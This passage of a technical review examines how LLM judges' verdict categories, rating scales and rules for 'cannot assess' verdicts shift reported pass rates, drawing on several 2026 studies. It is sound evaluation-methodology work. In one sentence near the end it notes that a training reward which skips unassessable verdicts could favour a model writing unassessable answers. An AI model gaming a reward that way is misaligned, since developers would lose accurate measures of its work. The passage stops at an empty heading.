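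That flexibility is useful when users know their own policy. A children's service might choose strict mode and a forum for adult fiction might choose loose mode, and both could use the same model. But to measure the benefit fairly, researchers would have to choose the mode before seeing the test results, for example by trying both on a separate sample of labeled prompts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, retested Qwen3Guard on four text benchmarks, reported the two modes separately, and obtained similar results. Loose mode scored higher on OpenAI Moderation (80.8 compared with 68.2), strict mode scored higher on the SafeRLHF responses (69.9 compared with 64.3), and the averages were 82.5 for loose and 81.1 for strict. Their own model had the highest average in their comparison, 83.7. Qwen3Guard would have ranked first, with an average of 84.2, if they had used its better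 mode for each benchmark.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Wang and colleagues' model produces a risk score from 0 to 100, and they set its pass threshold separately for each benchmark that supplies validation data. This is a sound way to adapt to each benchmark's policy, because the validation data are separate from the test data. But they didn't do the same for Qwen3Guard, so some of the difference between the models could come from how the threshold was set.

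A middle label can also be defined by content. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Its middle level, "potentially harmful", covers text that hints at a harmful method without enough detail to carry it out, and users decide whether to block it. They can judge from this definition what text they would let through if they didn't block it. "Controversial" gives less guidance because it means that policies differ on the text, without specifying what the text contains.

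### Two levels or three

Sharma and colleagues favor two levels and Verma and colleagues favor three, but both groups collected three-level verdicts and merged them afterwards. Neither asked a judge to grade the same work with only two options, so their results bear on how to score a middle verdict but don't settle whether a judge should be able to give one.

The case for two levels is strongest when the final decision is a pass or a fail. Under the strict rule, disagreements between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" don't affect the result. The relevant figure is then the macro F1 of 0.73 in *ResearchRubrics*, which measures how well the judges separate "satisfied" from the other two verdicts. That figure doesn't support the half-credit scores that the paper presents as its main result. Under half credit, confusing "partially satisfied" with either of the other verdicts changes the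 score by half the criterion's weight, and the three-level figure of 0.55 suggests that such errors are common. They may partly cancel out in an average over 2,593 criteria, but only if the judges err in both directions about equally often.

The best argument for three levels is that an evaluator can merge saved verdicts later but cannot split them. Qwen3Guard's users can apply two different policies to one set of labels, and *ResearchRubrics* lets readers work out a lenient score that it doesn't report. Neither would be possible if the judges had returned only "yes" or "no". The argument holds even if the middle verdict isn't especially accurate, but only if the evaluator chooses the pass rule before seeing the scores or reports the results under both rules.

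A third verdict is easier to justify when the evaluator can say what it covers and would treat those items differently. "Contradicted" in *SLR-Eval* identifies a specific error, and its penalty discourages guessing. "Partially satisfied" covers many kinds of incomplete work, and an evaluator who gives it half credit values them all equally.

Re-scoring cannot detect a response effect, however, and one could be large enough to matter here. If judges who could answer only "yes" or "no" had accepted about half of Gemini's partly satisfactory work and left their other verdicts unchanged, its score would have been close to the 67.7% it gets with half credit, rather than the 61.5% it gets under the strict rule.

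## The same items judged with different category sets

Several groups published experiments in 2026 in which LLM judges graded the same items with different sets of answer options, which can show whether the options affect the grades. One experiment compared a yes/no question with four named grades. Most of the others kept the question the same and changed the numbers the judge could choose from.

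### Yes/no and four grades for search results

Researchers who test search engines have traditionally relied on trained people to grade how relevant passages are to a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human graders on two collections built for the 2019 and 2020 Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations. The human graders rated passages as non-relevant (0), related (1), highly relevant (2) or perfectly relevant (3). TREC counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

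Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged the passages under two category sets. One set had only "relevant" and "non-relevant", and the other had the four grades the human annotators had used. A passage is overrated if the model's label is higher than the human label, and underrated if it is lower.

| Model and collection | Yes/no: overrated | Yes/no: underrated | Yes/no: excess pass rate in points | Four grades: overrated | Four grades: underrated |
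|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2019 | 37.8% | 3.7% | 34.1 | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama, 2019 | 18.8% | 11.1% | 7.7 | 49.7% | 12.2% |
| Mistral, 2019 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.1 | 54.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 2019 | 20.6% | 6.1% | 14.5 | 47.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemma, 2020 | 44.8% | 1.7% | 43.1 | 66.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama, 2020 | 18.6% | 6.2% | 12.4 | 51.1% | 8.0% |
| Mistral, 2020 | 22.3% | 4.4% | 18.0 | 55.1% | 7.5% |
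| Qwen, 2020 | 23.4% | 2.8% | 20.6 | 44.6% | 6.6% |

With a yes/no question, every overrated passage is a false pass and every underrated one is a false fail. The false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate is therefore the number of percentage points by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human one. All four models passed too many passages, but the size of the excess is a poor guide to accuracy. On the 2019 collection, Llama's pass rate was closer to the human rate than Qwen's because false fails offset more of its false passes, but Llama got 30% of the passages wrong and Qwen 27%.

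Overrating was much more common with four grades, but a longer scale leaves more room to overrate, so the increase doesn't mean that the models became more lenient. With two labels, a judge can overrate only the passages that people failed, while with four it can overrate any passage that people placed below the top grade. If all the labels are equally common and a judge guesses at random, it overrates 25% of passages with two labels and 37.5% with four.

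Many of the extra errors also don't affect a pass rate. Suppose the four grades are equally common and a judge rates every passage one grade too high, except those already at the top. It overrates 75% of the passages but wrongly passes only 25%, because only those that move from "related" to "highly relevant" cross TREC's pass line.

Yu and colleagues found that most of the errors were of this mild kind. The models seldom gave a non-relevant passage the top grade, but they often gave it one of the two middle grades, "related" or "highly relevant". Of those two, only "highly relevant" counts as a pass. If an evaluator also counted "related" as a pass, it would probably become a loophole category, because the models put so many non-relevant passages there.

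### Why four grades produced fewer false passes

Yu and colleagues also converted the four grades to pass or fail at TREC's cutoff to compare them with the yes/no verdicts. After this conversion, the four-grade version overrated fewer passages than the direct yes/no question did. They give no figures for this comparison, but they attribute the result to many of the four-grade errors being between grades on the same side of the cutoff.

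That explains why overrating drops when the grades are merged, but not why it drops below the yes/no level. Some passages that the judge called "relevant" when it had two options must have received a 0 or a 1 when it had four. This is a response effect, probably caused by the "related" grade. For example, a passage about feeding goldfish is on topic for the query "do goldfish grow" but doesn't answer it. A judge with only two labels may call the passage "relevant", but with four grades it can choose "related", which fits the passage well and counts as a fail.

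An intermediate category below the pass line can therefore lower the pass rate by taking in borderline cases that would otherwise pass, much as mock jurors acquitted less often when they could choose manslaughter. Other added options can raise the pass rate. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes judges that return only "yes" and "unsure", which makes the score too high.

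The comparison is confounded because the wording of the passing label also changed. A passage had to be "relevant" to pass the yes/no version and at least "highly relevant" to pass the other. The word "highly" might have reduced false passes even without a "related" grade. In ordinary English, a passage about feeding goldfish is arguably relevant to any question about goldfish, so some of the yes/no errors may come from a label that was looser than TREC's standard. An experiment with the labels "non-relevant", "related" and "relevant" would separate the two explanations.

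Fewer false passes also don't guarantee a more accurate pass rate, because a stricter line can produce more false fails. Yu and colleagues don't report how many false fails there were after the conversion. Some false passes also remained, since any passage that a judge overrates by two grades or more must cross the line. The published averages imply that Qwen overrated at least 5% of passages by that much on the 2019 collection, and Gemma at least 14% on the 2020 one.

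Another experiment in the paper suggests why the intermediate grades hold such a mixture. The researchers took passages that both people and models had graded as non-relevant and added one sentence at the start. Some of these sentences answered the query without using its words, for example by stating that certain orange fish keep getting bigger. Others contained the words "goldfish" and "grow" without answering the query. Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to passages with the real answer and rarely gave a 3. Gemma gave similar grades to passages that only contained the words, so its intermediate grades did not distinguish passages that answered the query from those that only shared its vocabulary. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Qwen and Mistral did so less often.

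Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be better suited to coarse judgments, partly because the models agreed less with people when using four grades. But when the researchers merged the four grades into two, they found fewer false passes than when they asked for two grades directly, which suggests that four grades may be better for estimating a pass rate. The evidence is limited to small models, short passages and variations of one prompt, and the researchers note that the models may have seen the human grades during training.

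### Changing only the numbers

An evaluator can change a numerical scale without changing the criterion. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model scored each text on 16 scales. The scales had ranges of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and were either centered on zero or free of negative numbers.

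The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided it into equal thirds: low, middle and high. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. Changing the length of the scale moved 18.2% of texts to a different third, allowing or forbidding decimals moved 19.2%, and adding or removing negative numbers moved 20.3%. The share that moved varied widely by subject, from 8% to 10% of film reviews to 29% to 40% of comments scored for toxicity. A detailed rubric did almost nothing to steady the scores.

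Some of these changes would have happened even without a change of scale. The three open-weight models ran with settings that introduce randomness, and the comparison doesn't include repeat runs on the same scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when models rated the same answer ten times on an unchanged scale, at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. That figure includes changes too small to move a score into a different third, and it comes from older models, but it is still large enough that the scales can't explain all of the 20%.

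Changing the scale can raise some ratings and lower others without changing the pass rate, but in the toxicity results the pass rate did change. On scales that allowed decimals, the models placed 12–22% of comments in the high third when the scale had no negative numbers, and 47–52% when it was centered on zero. If a forum removed every comment in the high third, 78–88% of comments would pass on the first kind of scale and about half on the second.

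Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale went below 0. The prompt had told them to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. Suppose a judge considers a comment 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives a 4, which is in the middle third. On a scale from −5 to 5, a judge that treats 0 as "not toxic" gives a 2, which is 70% of the way up the scale and in the high third.

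In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that changing the scale alone could shift average toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 7, mainly because a version from −3 to 3 raised the ratings. A higher toxicity score is worse, so this lowers the pass rate. Negative numbers also raised ratings in the survey experiments by Schwarz and colleagues.

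The middle third of the scale held between 8% and 27% of the film reviews, depending on the scale. If an evaluator treated that third as a middle category, counting it as a pass instead of a fail would raise the pass rate by 8 points with one scale and 27 points with another, on the same reviews.

### Scores that cluster on round numbers

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 numerical ranges, some deliberately unusual. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, conversation and instruction following, then graded its own answers on every range. They prompted it to give each answer one number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality. They then converted the scores to a 0–100 scale and used the 0–5 range as the baseline.

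Across the other 12 ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the standard by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average fell from 97.4 to 89.9 with a range of 0.74 to 1.48, and to 88.3 with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody would choose these ranges in practice, but the common ranges 0–10 and 0–100 also lowered the average, both to 93.3.

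The odd ranges show how the shift comes about. When the range was 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave the maximum, 7.0, to 77.9% of the answers. When it was 6.2 to 7.2, the judge still gave 7.0 to 58.5%, although 7.0 was no longer the maximum. A 7.0 converts to 100 on the first range and 80 on the second. The judge seems to have favored a familiar number without fully adjusting to the limits of the range.

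Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer reduced the differences between scales, especially where correctness is clear-cut. With the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of mathematics scores that differed from the standard by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%, but on Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The differences also depended on the judge model. When 17 models graded on both 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model.

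These results come from prompts without a rubric, so the effect may be smaller for a judge given a definition of each score. But Jo and colleagues found that detailed criteria did not help, which is a reason to doubt that a rubric would remove the effect.

### What a fixed pass mark does to a shifted score

Kim and colleagues report average scores, but their counts are detailed enough to set limits on some pass rates. Suppose an evaluator converts every score to a 0–100 scale and passes anything at 90 or above.

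| Range offered to the judge | Share of answers given 7.0 | 7.0 after conversion | Pass rate with a pass mark of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | At least 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 58.5% | 80 | At most 41.5% |

The same judge scores the same answers in both rows, but the pass rate falls by at least 36 points. With a pass mark of 75, an answer given 7.0 would pass on either range, and the fall could be much smaller.

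More generally, suppose every score falls by d points and the pass mark stays at t. The answers that now fail are those that used to score at least t but less than t + d:

fall in pass rate = share of answers with t ≤ old score < t + d

If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a fall of 7.5 points would lower the pass rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. LLM judges bunch their scores, so the same fall tends to change the pass rate either very little or a lot, depending on the pass mark. Suppose 80% of answers score exactly 100 and the rest score below 80. If every score falls by 7.5 points, the top group scores 92.5, so the pass rate stays at 80% with a pass mark of 90 but drops to zero with a pass mark of 95.

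Bunching is common on ordinary scales too. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. Between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five, depending on the model. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave 70% of the responses a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85. Raising the pass mark by one point, from 75 to 76, would fail all the responses clustered at 75.

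A pass mark for a whole system has the same weakness. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight systems on Arena-Hard, and it ranked them in the same order on all six score ranges tested. But if a company released only systems that averaged at least 90, the range would affect which ones qualified. On the 0–5 range, GPT-5-mini (96.4) and GPT-OSS-120B (91.1) would both qualify. On 0–10, only GPT-5-mini would (92.2, against 87.6 for GPT-OSS-120B), and on 0.74–1.48, neither would.

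An evaluator who changes a scale therefore needs to reset the pass mark, for example by finding the score on the new scale that best separates work experts would pass from work they would fail. Converting the old mark proportionally assumes that the judge's scores change in proportion to the scale, and these experiments show that they often don't.

### Which scale agrees best with people?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the more conventional 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items from six benchmarks on each scale. All raters could use fractions, so the longer scales offered larger numbers but no finer distinctions.

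The researchers averaged the ratings within each group and compared the two averages using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if one group consistently rates higher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

The advantage of 0–5 is small and doesn't hold for every task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0–100 did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each result rests on only 25 items. The human ratings could also have changed with the scale, so a difference in agreement may not come from the models. The six men in the study agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), which may explain part of the weak result for 0–10.

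Li and colleagues also compared each model's ratings of 5,497 items across the three scales. On the same measure, agreement between a model's own ratings averaged about 0.95 for toxicity and moral choices, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. This result, like Jo and colleagues' on toxicity and Kim and colleagues' on Arena-Hard, suggests that the scale matters more when the judge has no clear standard to apply. However, the models ran with randomness turned on, and repeated ratings would be expected to vary most on open-ended questions, so randomness may explain some of the lower agreement on MT-Bench.

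A judge can have a high intraclass correlation with human raters and still produce an inaccurate pass rate, because the correlation covers the whole scale, while the pass rate depends only on which side of the pass mark each item falls. For example, the judge could agree closely with people about very good and very bad answers but be too lenient with those near the mark.

### Has anyone isolated an added middle category?

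None of these experiments reports the pass rate before and after adding one middle category to an otherwise unchanged category set.

| Experiment | Options compared | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes/no and four grades | Overrating and underrating, which give the excess pass rate for yes/no only |
| Jo and colleagues | 16 numerical scales | Share of texts that change category, and the size of each category |
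| Kim and colleagues | 13 numerical ranges | Average scores, and the share of scores that move by more than 10 or 20 points |
| Li and colleagues | 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 | Agreement with people and between scales |
| Gondara and colleagues | Accept/reject, 1–5, 0–100 and comparisons | Ties, and agreement with scores from GPT-4 |

The category sizes in the toxicity experiment come closest to a pass rate under two versions of a scale, but that experiment changed the scale's numbers. Yu and colleagues did add intermediate grades, but they added two at once, renamed the passing label, and reported no pass rate for the four-grade version.

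Gondara and colleagues have the most suitable design. Their judges received the same responses and the same instructions, except for the last line. In one version, the judges answered "accept" or "reject" to whether the response was "of acceptable quality". In another, they scored it from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "acceptable". A pass mark of 3 therefore matches the wording of the yes/no question, whereas the wording changed in the search experiment. The judges also ran without random sampling, so chance would explain less of any difference.

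The researchers were studying how to select training data, so they measured how often responses tied for the best score rather than how many passed. With accept/reject, the top responses tied in 77–78% of prompts, and the selection among them was random. The researchers recommend a 1–5 or 0–100 scale because of these ties. Ties matter little for a pass rate, since the judge doesn't have to pick a winner.

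Their tie rates narrow down the possible yes/no pass rates. If a judge accepts a share p of responses, two random responses get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². The Nemotron model's tie rate was 0.578, so it accepted about 30% or about 70% of the responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted close to half. This calculation doesn't work for the 1–5 scores, because many different score distributions produce the same tie rate.

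A transition table from the saved verdicts would fill the gap. It would show, for example, how many responses the judge rejected when it could only accept or reject, but gave a 3 when it had five categories. The table would still measure only the effect of going from two categories to five. To isolate the effect of a middle category, the researchers would need another run with three options: reject, borderline and accept.

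## Verdicts for uncertain, mixed or unassessable cases

A judge may choose a middle verdict such as "partly satisfied" because the work is partly good, because the judge is unsure, or because the evidence is mixed or missing. Only the first reason concerns the quality of the work.

Suppose a rubric requires a report on a bridge to give its length and the year it opened, and the judge checks both against a set of sources. Four reports receive "partly satisfied". One gives the right length but leaves out the year. Another gives both, but the judge can't tell whether the year refers to this bridge or to an older one beside it. A third says 1937, which one source supports and another contradicts. For the fourth, the file with the opening date failed to load, so the judge couldn't check the year.

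The first report meets half of the criterion, so half credit is reasonable if half of the information is useful. For the second, half credit is only a placeholder, because the report either gives the right year or it doesn't, and someone who knows the two bridges could check. Until someone does, an evaluator who worries about false passes could fail the report.

A second reader wouldn't help with the third report, because they would find the same conflict in the sources. The evaluator has to decide what the criterion requires when sources disagree, for example whether to accept either year or require the report to mention both. The fourth report should be graded again with the missing file. If nobody can recover the file, the evaluator can leave the item out and say so.

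No single pass rule suits all four cases, and no rule can treat them differently when they share a label. Survey researchers found a similar problem with "neither agree nor disagree", which people often choose when they have no opinion.

### Judges that rarely say no

Some rubrics give uncertainty its own verdict, such as "unsure", and leave those items out of the score. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* reports that some judges return only "yes" and "unsure", and that some answer "unsure" to everything, but it gives no counts or citation for either claim.

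If a judge checks ten statements and answers "yes" once and "unsure" nine times, excluding the "unsure" verdicts gives a score of 1 out of 1, or 100%. If all ten verdicts are "unsure", there is no score, because nothing remains to divide by. Some systems instead count "unsure" as 0.5, which lowers the first score to 55%. But a judge that never answers "no" still can't give a score below 50%, however poor the work is.

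### Judges that pick a side

There is better evidence for the opposite error. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether LLM judges use a verdict for mixed or missing evidence when the rubric offers one. The judges checked 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting for 150 of these claims and insufficient for 35. The other 100 have a clear answer.

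One of the conflicting claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. Human annotators collected evidence that masks don't cause it in healthy people, with a caveat about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three judges received both the finding and the caveat in the prompt and answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The table shows how often judges answered "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was neither. The panel's answer was the majority vote of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini).

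| Judge | Picked a side, evidence mixed | Picked a side, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

Because the last column has only 35 claims, three or four verdicts change a rate by about ten points. On a second dataset, which combines contradictory Wikipedia sources, the four single judges picked a side on 24–38% of the mixed claims. Three of them did so even more often when the evidence was missing, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence. Xu says the cause may be that training and evaluation tend to reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, but didn't test this explanation.

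These rates would have been much higher with a plainer prompt. The prompt that produced them listed the situations that call for "conflicting", told the judges not to label them "refutes", and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that only named the four labels, the single judges picked a side on 59–64% of the mixed AVeriTeC claims.

The same judge can overuse and underuse a verdict. Mistral Small 4 picked a side less often than any other single judge, but it also called 18% of the clear claims "conflicting". The panel showed a similar trade-off. Without the "conflicting" option, it picked a side on 88.7% of the mixed claims and got 95% of the clear ones right. With the option, those figures fell to 18.7% and 78%. The panel used the new verdict for most of the mixed claims and for some of the clear ones. However, the detailed instructions came with the option, so this comparison can't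 separate the effect of the label from that of the instructions' wording.

These published figures don't show which way a pass rate would move, because they combine two kinds of error. If only "supports" counts as a pass, a judge that answers "supports" to a mixed claim wrongly passes it, while one that answers "refutes" still fails it, though for the wrong reason.

The labels treated as correct are also open to question. AVeriTeC reports fairly good overall agreement among its annotators, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.619, but doesn't report agreement on the "conflicting" label separately. Xu designed an independent check of the labels but didn't complete it. Picking a side may have been reasonable in some of the cases counted as errors.

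### Mixed evidence does not make a judge unsure

Setting aside verdicts in which judges report low confidence catches only some of these errors, because a judge can strongly favor one side of a real conflict. Xu's panel was almost as confident when it wrongly picked a side (0.902 on average) as when it correctly did so (0.933). Accepting a side only when confidence was at least 0.90 cut the error on mixed claims from 18.7% to 10.7%, but it also cut correct verdicts on clear claims from 78% to 65%.

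Some judges can identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a separate call, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 mixed claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. For clear claims they had judged correctly, they reported both only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a test Xu had set in advance to check whether the question worked, so their results are inconclusive.

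Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. When the judges still picked a side on a mixed claim, their lists contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. In those cases the judge had found the opposing evidence before giving its verdict, which a separate call could not show. An evaluator could therefore ask whether the evidence conflicts as a separate criterion, and have software combine the answer with the verdict.

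Voting can also hide a conflict. Xu examined 27 cases in which the panel had wrongly picked a side. All three judges chose the same side in 14 of them, and in the other 13, one judge declined to pick a side but was outvoted. A rule that returned "conflicting" whenever any judge did reduced the error on mixed claims to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy on clear claims to 67%.

### Why an unsure judge may not abstain

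A judge may be unlikely to answer "cannot assess" even when its own output indicates uncertainty. This is easier to see with Jev, one of the models tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, because it returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of written text. On the yes/no criteria, which concern chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies, one version of the question offered "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". The software took the most probable answer as the verdict.

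Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 51% to "met", 49% to "unmet" and 0% to "cannot assess". The judge has all the information it needs, but the case is close. If the probabilities are instead 40%, 35% and 25%, the verdict is still "met", despite a one in four chance that the item can't be assessed. A count of "cannot assess" verdicts would miss the uncertainty in both cases. The probabilities would show it, but an LLM judge that returns only a label and an explanation doesn't report them.

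Evaluators can use confidence to decide which verdicts need another look. Jev's confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones on most of the study's multi-level rubrics. Sending its least confident verdicts to an LLM judge cut costs but barely improved accuracy. With a second judge from the cheaper tier of models, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even though the confidence cutoff was chosen using the correct answers.

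The gain was small because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the cheaper LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. For a more accurate pass rate, a person is probably a better second reader of doubtful items than another model.

### A fifth verdict for medical advice

A verdict can also record that the answer being judged did not commit to a conclusion. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied advice that language models gave on 60 patient cases. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted each written answer into one of four urgency levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room.

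Some answers didn't fit any of these levels. For example, the model Gemma 3 12B told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency room if their reading was above 180/120, to a clinic within a day or so if it was lower but still high, and otherwise to see a doctor within two weeks. It then asked for the reading. Both judges recorded this as "see a doctor in the next few weeks".

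The researchers reran the judges with the same definitions plus a "deferred" verdict, for answers that named no time frame or made the urgency depend on information the patient had yet to give. Both judges moved the same four of Gemma's 60 answers from the "next few weeks" level to "deferred". GPT-5.2 also moved a fifth answer to "deferred".

The researchers added one verdict and left the others unchanged, so this is close to the clean test that the experiments on rating scales lacked. However, the new verdict is a separate option rather than an intermediate urgency level.

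| Judge | Correct with four verdicts | Correct with five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.7% (43 of 60) | 65.0% (39 of 60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.7% (43 of 60) | 66.7% (40 of 60) |

Accuracy fell because no case had "deferred" as its correct answer, so every answer moved there counted as wrong. Claude's count fell by three, not four, because the blood pressure case had already been wrong: its correct level was 24 to 48 hours or the emergency room. (The paper says elsewhere that all four answers had counted as correct, which doesn't match its own list of labels.)

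Neither scoring is satisfactory. With four verdicts, three of the four answers passed as advice to wait a few weeks, which isn't quite what they said. With five verdicts, all four answers failed, although a clinician who didn't know the judges' labels considered three of the deferrals appropriate. A fair pass rule would depend on whether the patient's case justified waiting for more information, which the label "deferred" doesn't record.

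These counts are very small. Four out of 60 is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%. The rate also depends on the model tested. The judges agreed on two deferrals among Qwen3-8B's answers and none among those of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. The clinician's sample had only 16 answers, which the researchers chose to include all four of Gemma 3 12B's deferrals.

### Counting the items without a verdict

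A pass rule must specify how to handle a "cannot assess" verdict. Autorubric uses the same basic formula as *ResearchRubrics*, dividing the sum of the weighted verdicts by the sum of the positive weights. Its default setting, "skip", removes the criterion from both sums. "Partial" keeps the criterion and gives it a set value, such as 0.5. "Zero" and "fail" also keep it, and for an ordinary requirement either one adds nothing to the score. But for a criterion that describes a fault, a value of zero waives the penalty, the same problem as under the strict rule.

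Suppose a judge grades 100 equally weighted requirements, marking 56 as "met", 24 as "unmet" and 20 as "cannot assess".

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 56 / 80 | 70% |
| Half credit | (56 + 10) / 100 | 66% |
| Zero or fail | 56 / 100 | 56% |

If p is the share of all items that pass and u is the share without a verdict, skipping the items without a verdict gives a pass rate of p / (1 − u). This is equivalent to assuming that the skipped items would pass as often as the rest, which is 70% of the time in this example. Skipping therefore gives a higher pass rate than half credit whenever more than half of the assessed items pass. The assumption is reasonable if files fail to load at random, but much less so if the judge abstains on the hardest or worst-written answers.

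Skipping can also raise the pass rate without any new passes. If the judge moved ten of the 24 failures to "cannot assess", the rate would rise from 70% to 80%, because the 56 passes would be divided by 70 items instead of 80. Under the "fail" setting, it would stay at 56%. When developers use the score as a training reward, skipping could favor a model that writes unassessable answers over one that writes wrong answers.

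The ranking of two systems can change for the same reason. Suppose a second system has 66 passes, 30 failures and 4 items without a verdict. Skipping the unscored items puts the system above ahead, at 70% to 68.8%. Half credit puts the second system ahead, at 68% to 66%, and counting the unscored items as failures widens its lead to ten points. One remedy is to compare the systems only on items where both received a verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does this when it compares the accuracy of two judges. The remaining items may be easier than the full set, but both systems are scored on the same ones.

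When the software scores each answer separately, skipping "cannot assess" verdicts can let a single verdict move the score from 100% to 0. A report with ten equally weighted requirements, one judged "met" and nine "cannot assess", scores 100%. If the one that was met also becomes "cannot assess", no requirements remain and the score is 0, as Rao and Callison-Burch specify. If the rubric also has a criterion for a fault, and the judge finds that the report doesn't commit it, the score returns to 100%, because the formula starts from full marks when only penalties remain.

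The combined score for several reports also depends on whether their scores are averaged or their requirements are pooled. Suppose a second report meets eight requirements and fails two, for a score of 80%. Averaging this with the 100% score of the report that had only one assessed requirement gives 90%. Pooling the requirements gives 9 out of 11, or 82%, because the first report then contributes only one item.

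The best way to treat a missing verdict depends on why it is missing. Skipping a criterion is right when it doesn't apply. One criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot dataset is how specific the advice is, and 9 of the 100 conversations are labeled "N/A" for it because the user's question doesn't call for advice. Failing those replies would penalize them for leaving out unneeded advice.

For other cases, UK AISI's scoring policy for Inspect is a useful guide because it separates failures by the system under test from failures by the judge. If the system refuses, returns nothing or ignores the required format, its answer scores zero and stays in the denominator. If the judge's grade is unreadable, the item is removed from the denominator, as in the earlier four-sample example. An evaluator could treat "cannot assess" the same way. A report should fail if it refers to an attachment its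 author never produced, but it should be graded again or left out if the evaluator's software lost the attachment.

Inspect records how many items were scored and how many were not, but these counts don't always show when verdicts are missing. By default, it averages only the readable verdicts for each item. If an evaluation runs an item twice and the judge gives one verdict of "correct" and one that is unreadable, the item scores 1.0 and counts as fully scored.

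Reporting the lowest and highest possible pass rates shows how much the missing items could change the result. In the example with 100 requirements, the rate would be 56% if all 20 missing items failed and 76% if they all passed. "70% of the 80 items assessed, with a possible range of 56% to 76% for all 100" is much more informative than "70%". If release requires a 75% pass rate, at least 19 of the 20 missing items would have to pass.

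## How definitions and default instructions move the boundary

An evaluator can change a pass rate without changing the names of the verdicts. A rubric might define "satisfied" as meeting every part of a requirement, or only as addressing it. Many rubrics also contain a default instruction, which tells the judge what to choose when it is unsure. If 15 of 100 answers are doubtful, passing them by default gives a pass rate 15 percentage points higher than failing them.

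### Longer instructions with the same two verdicts

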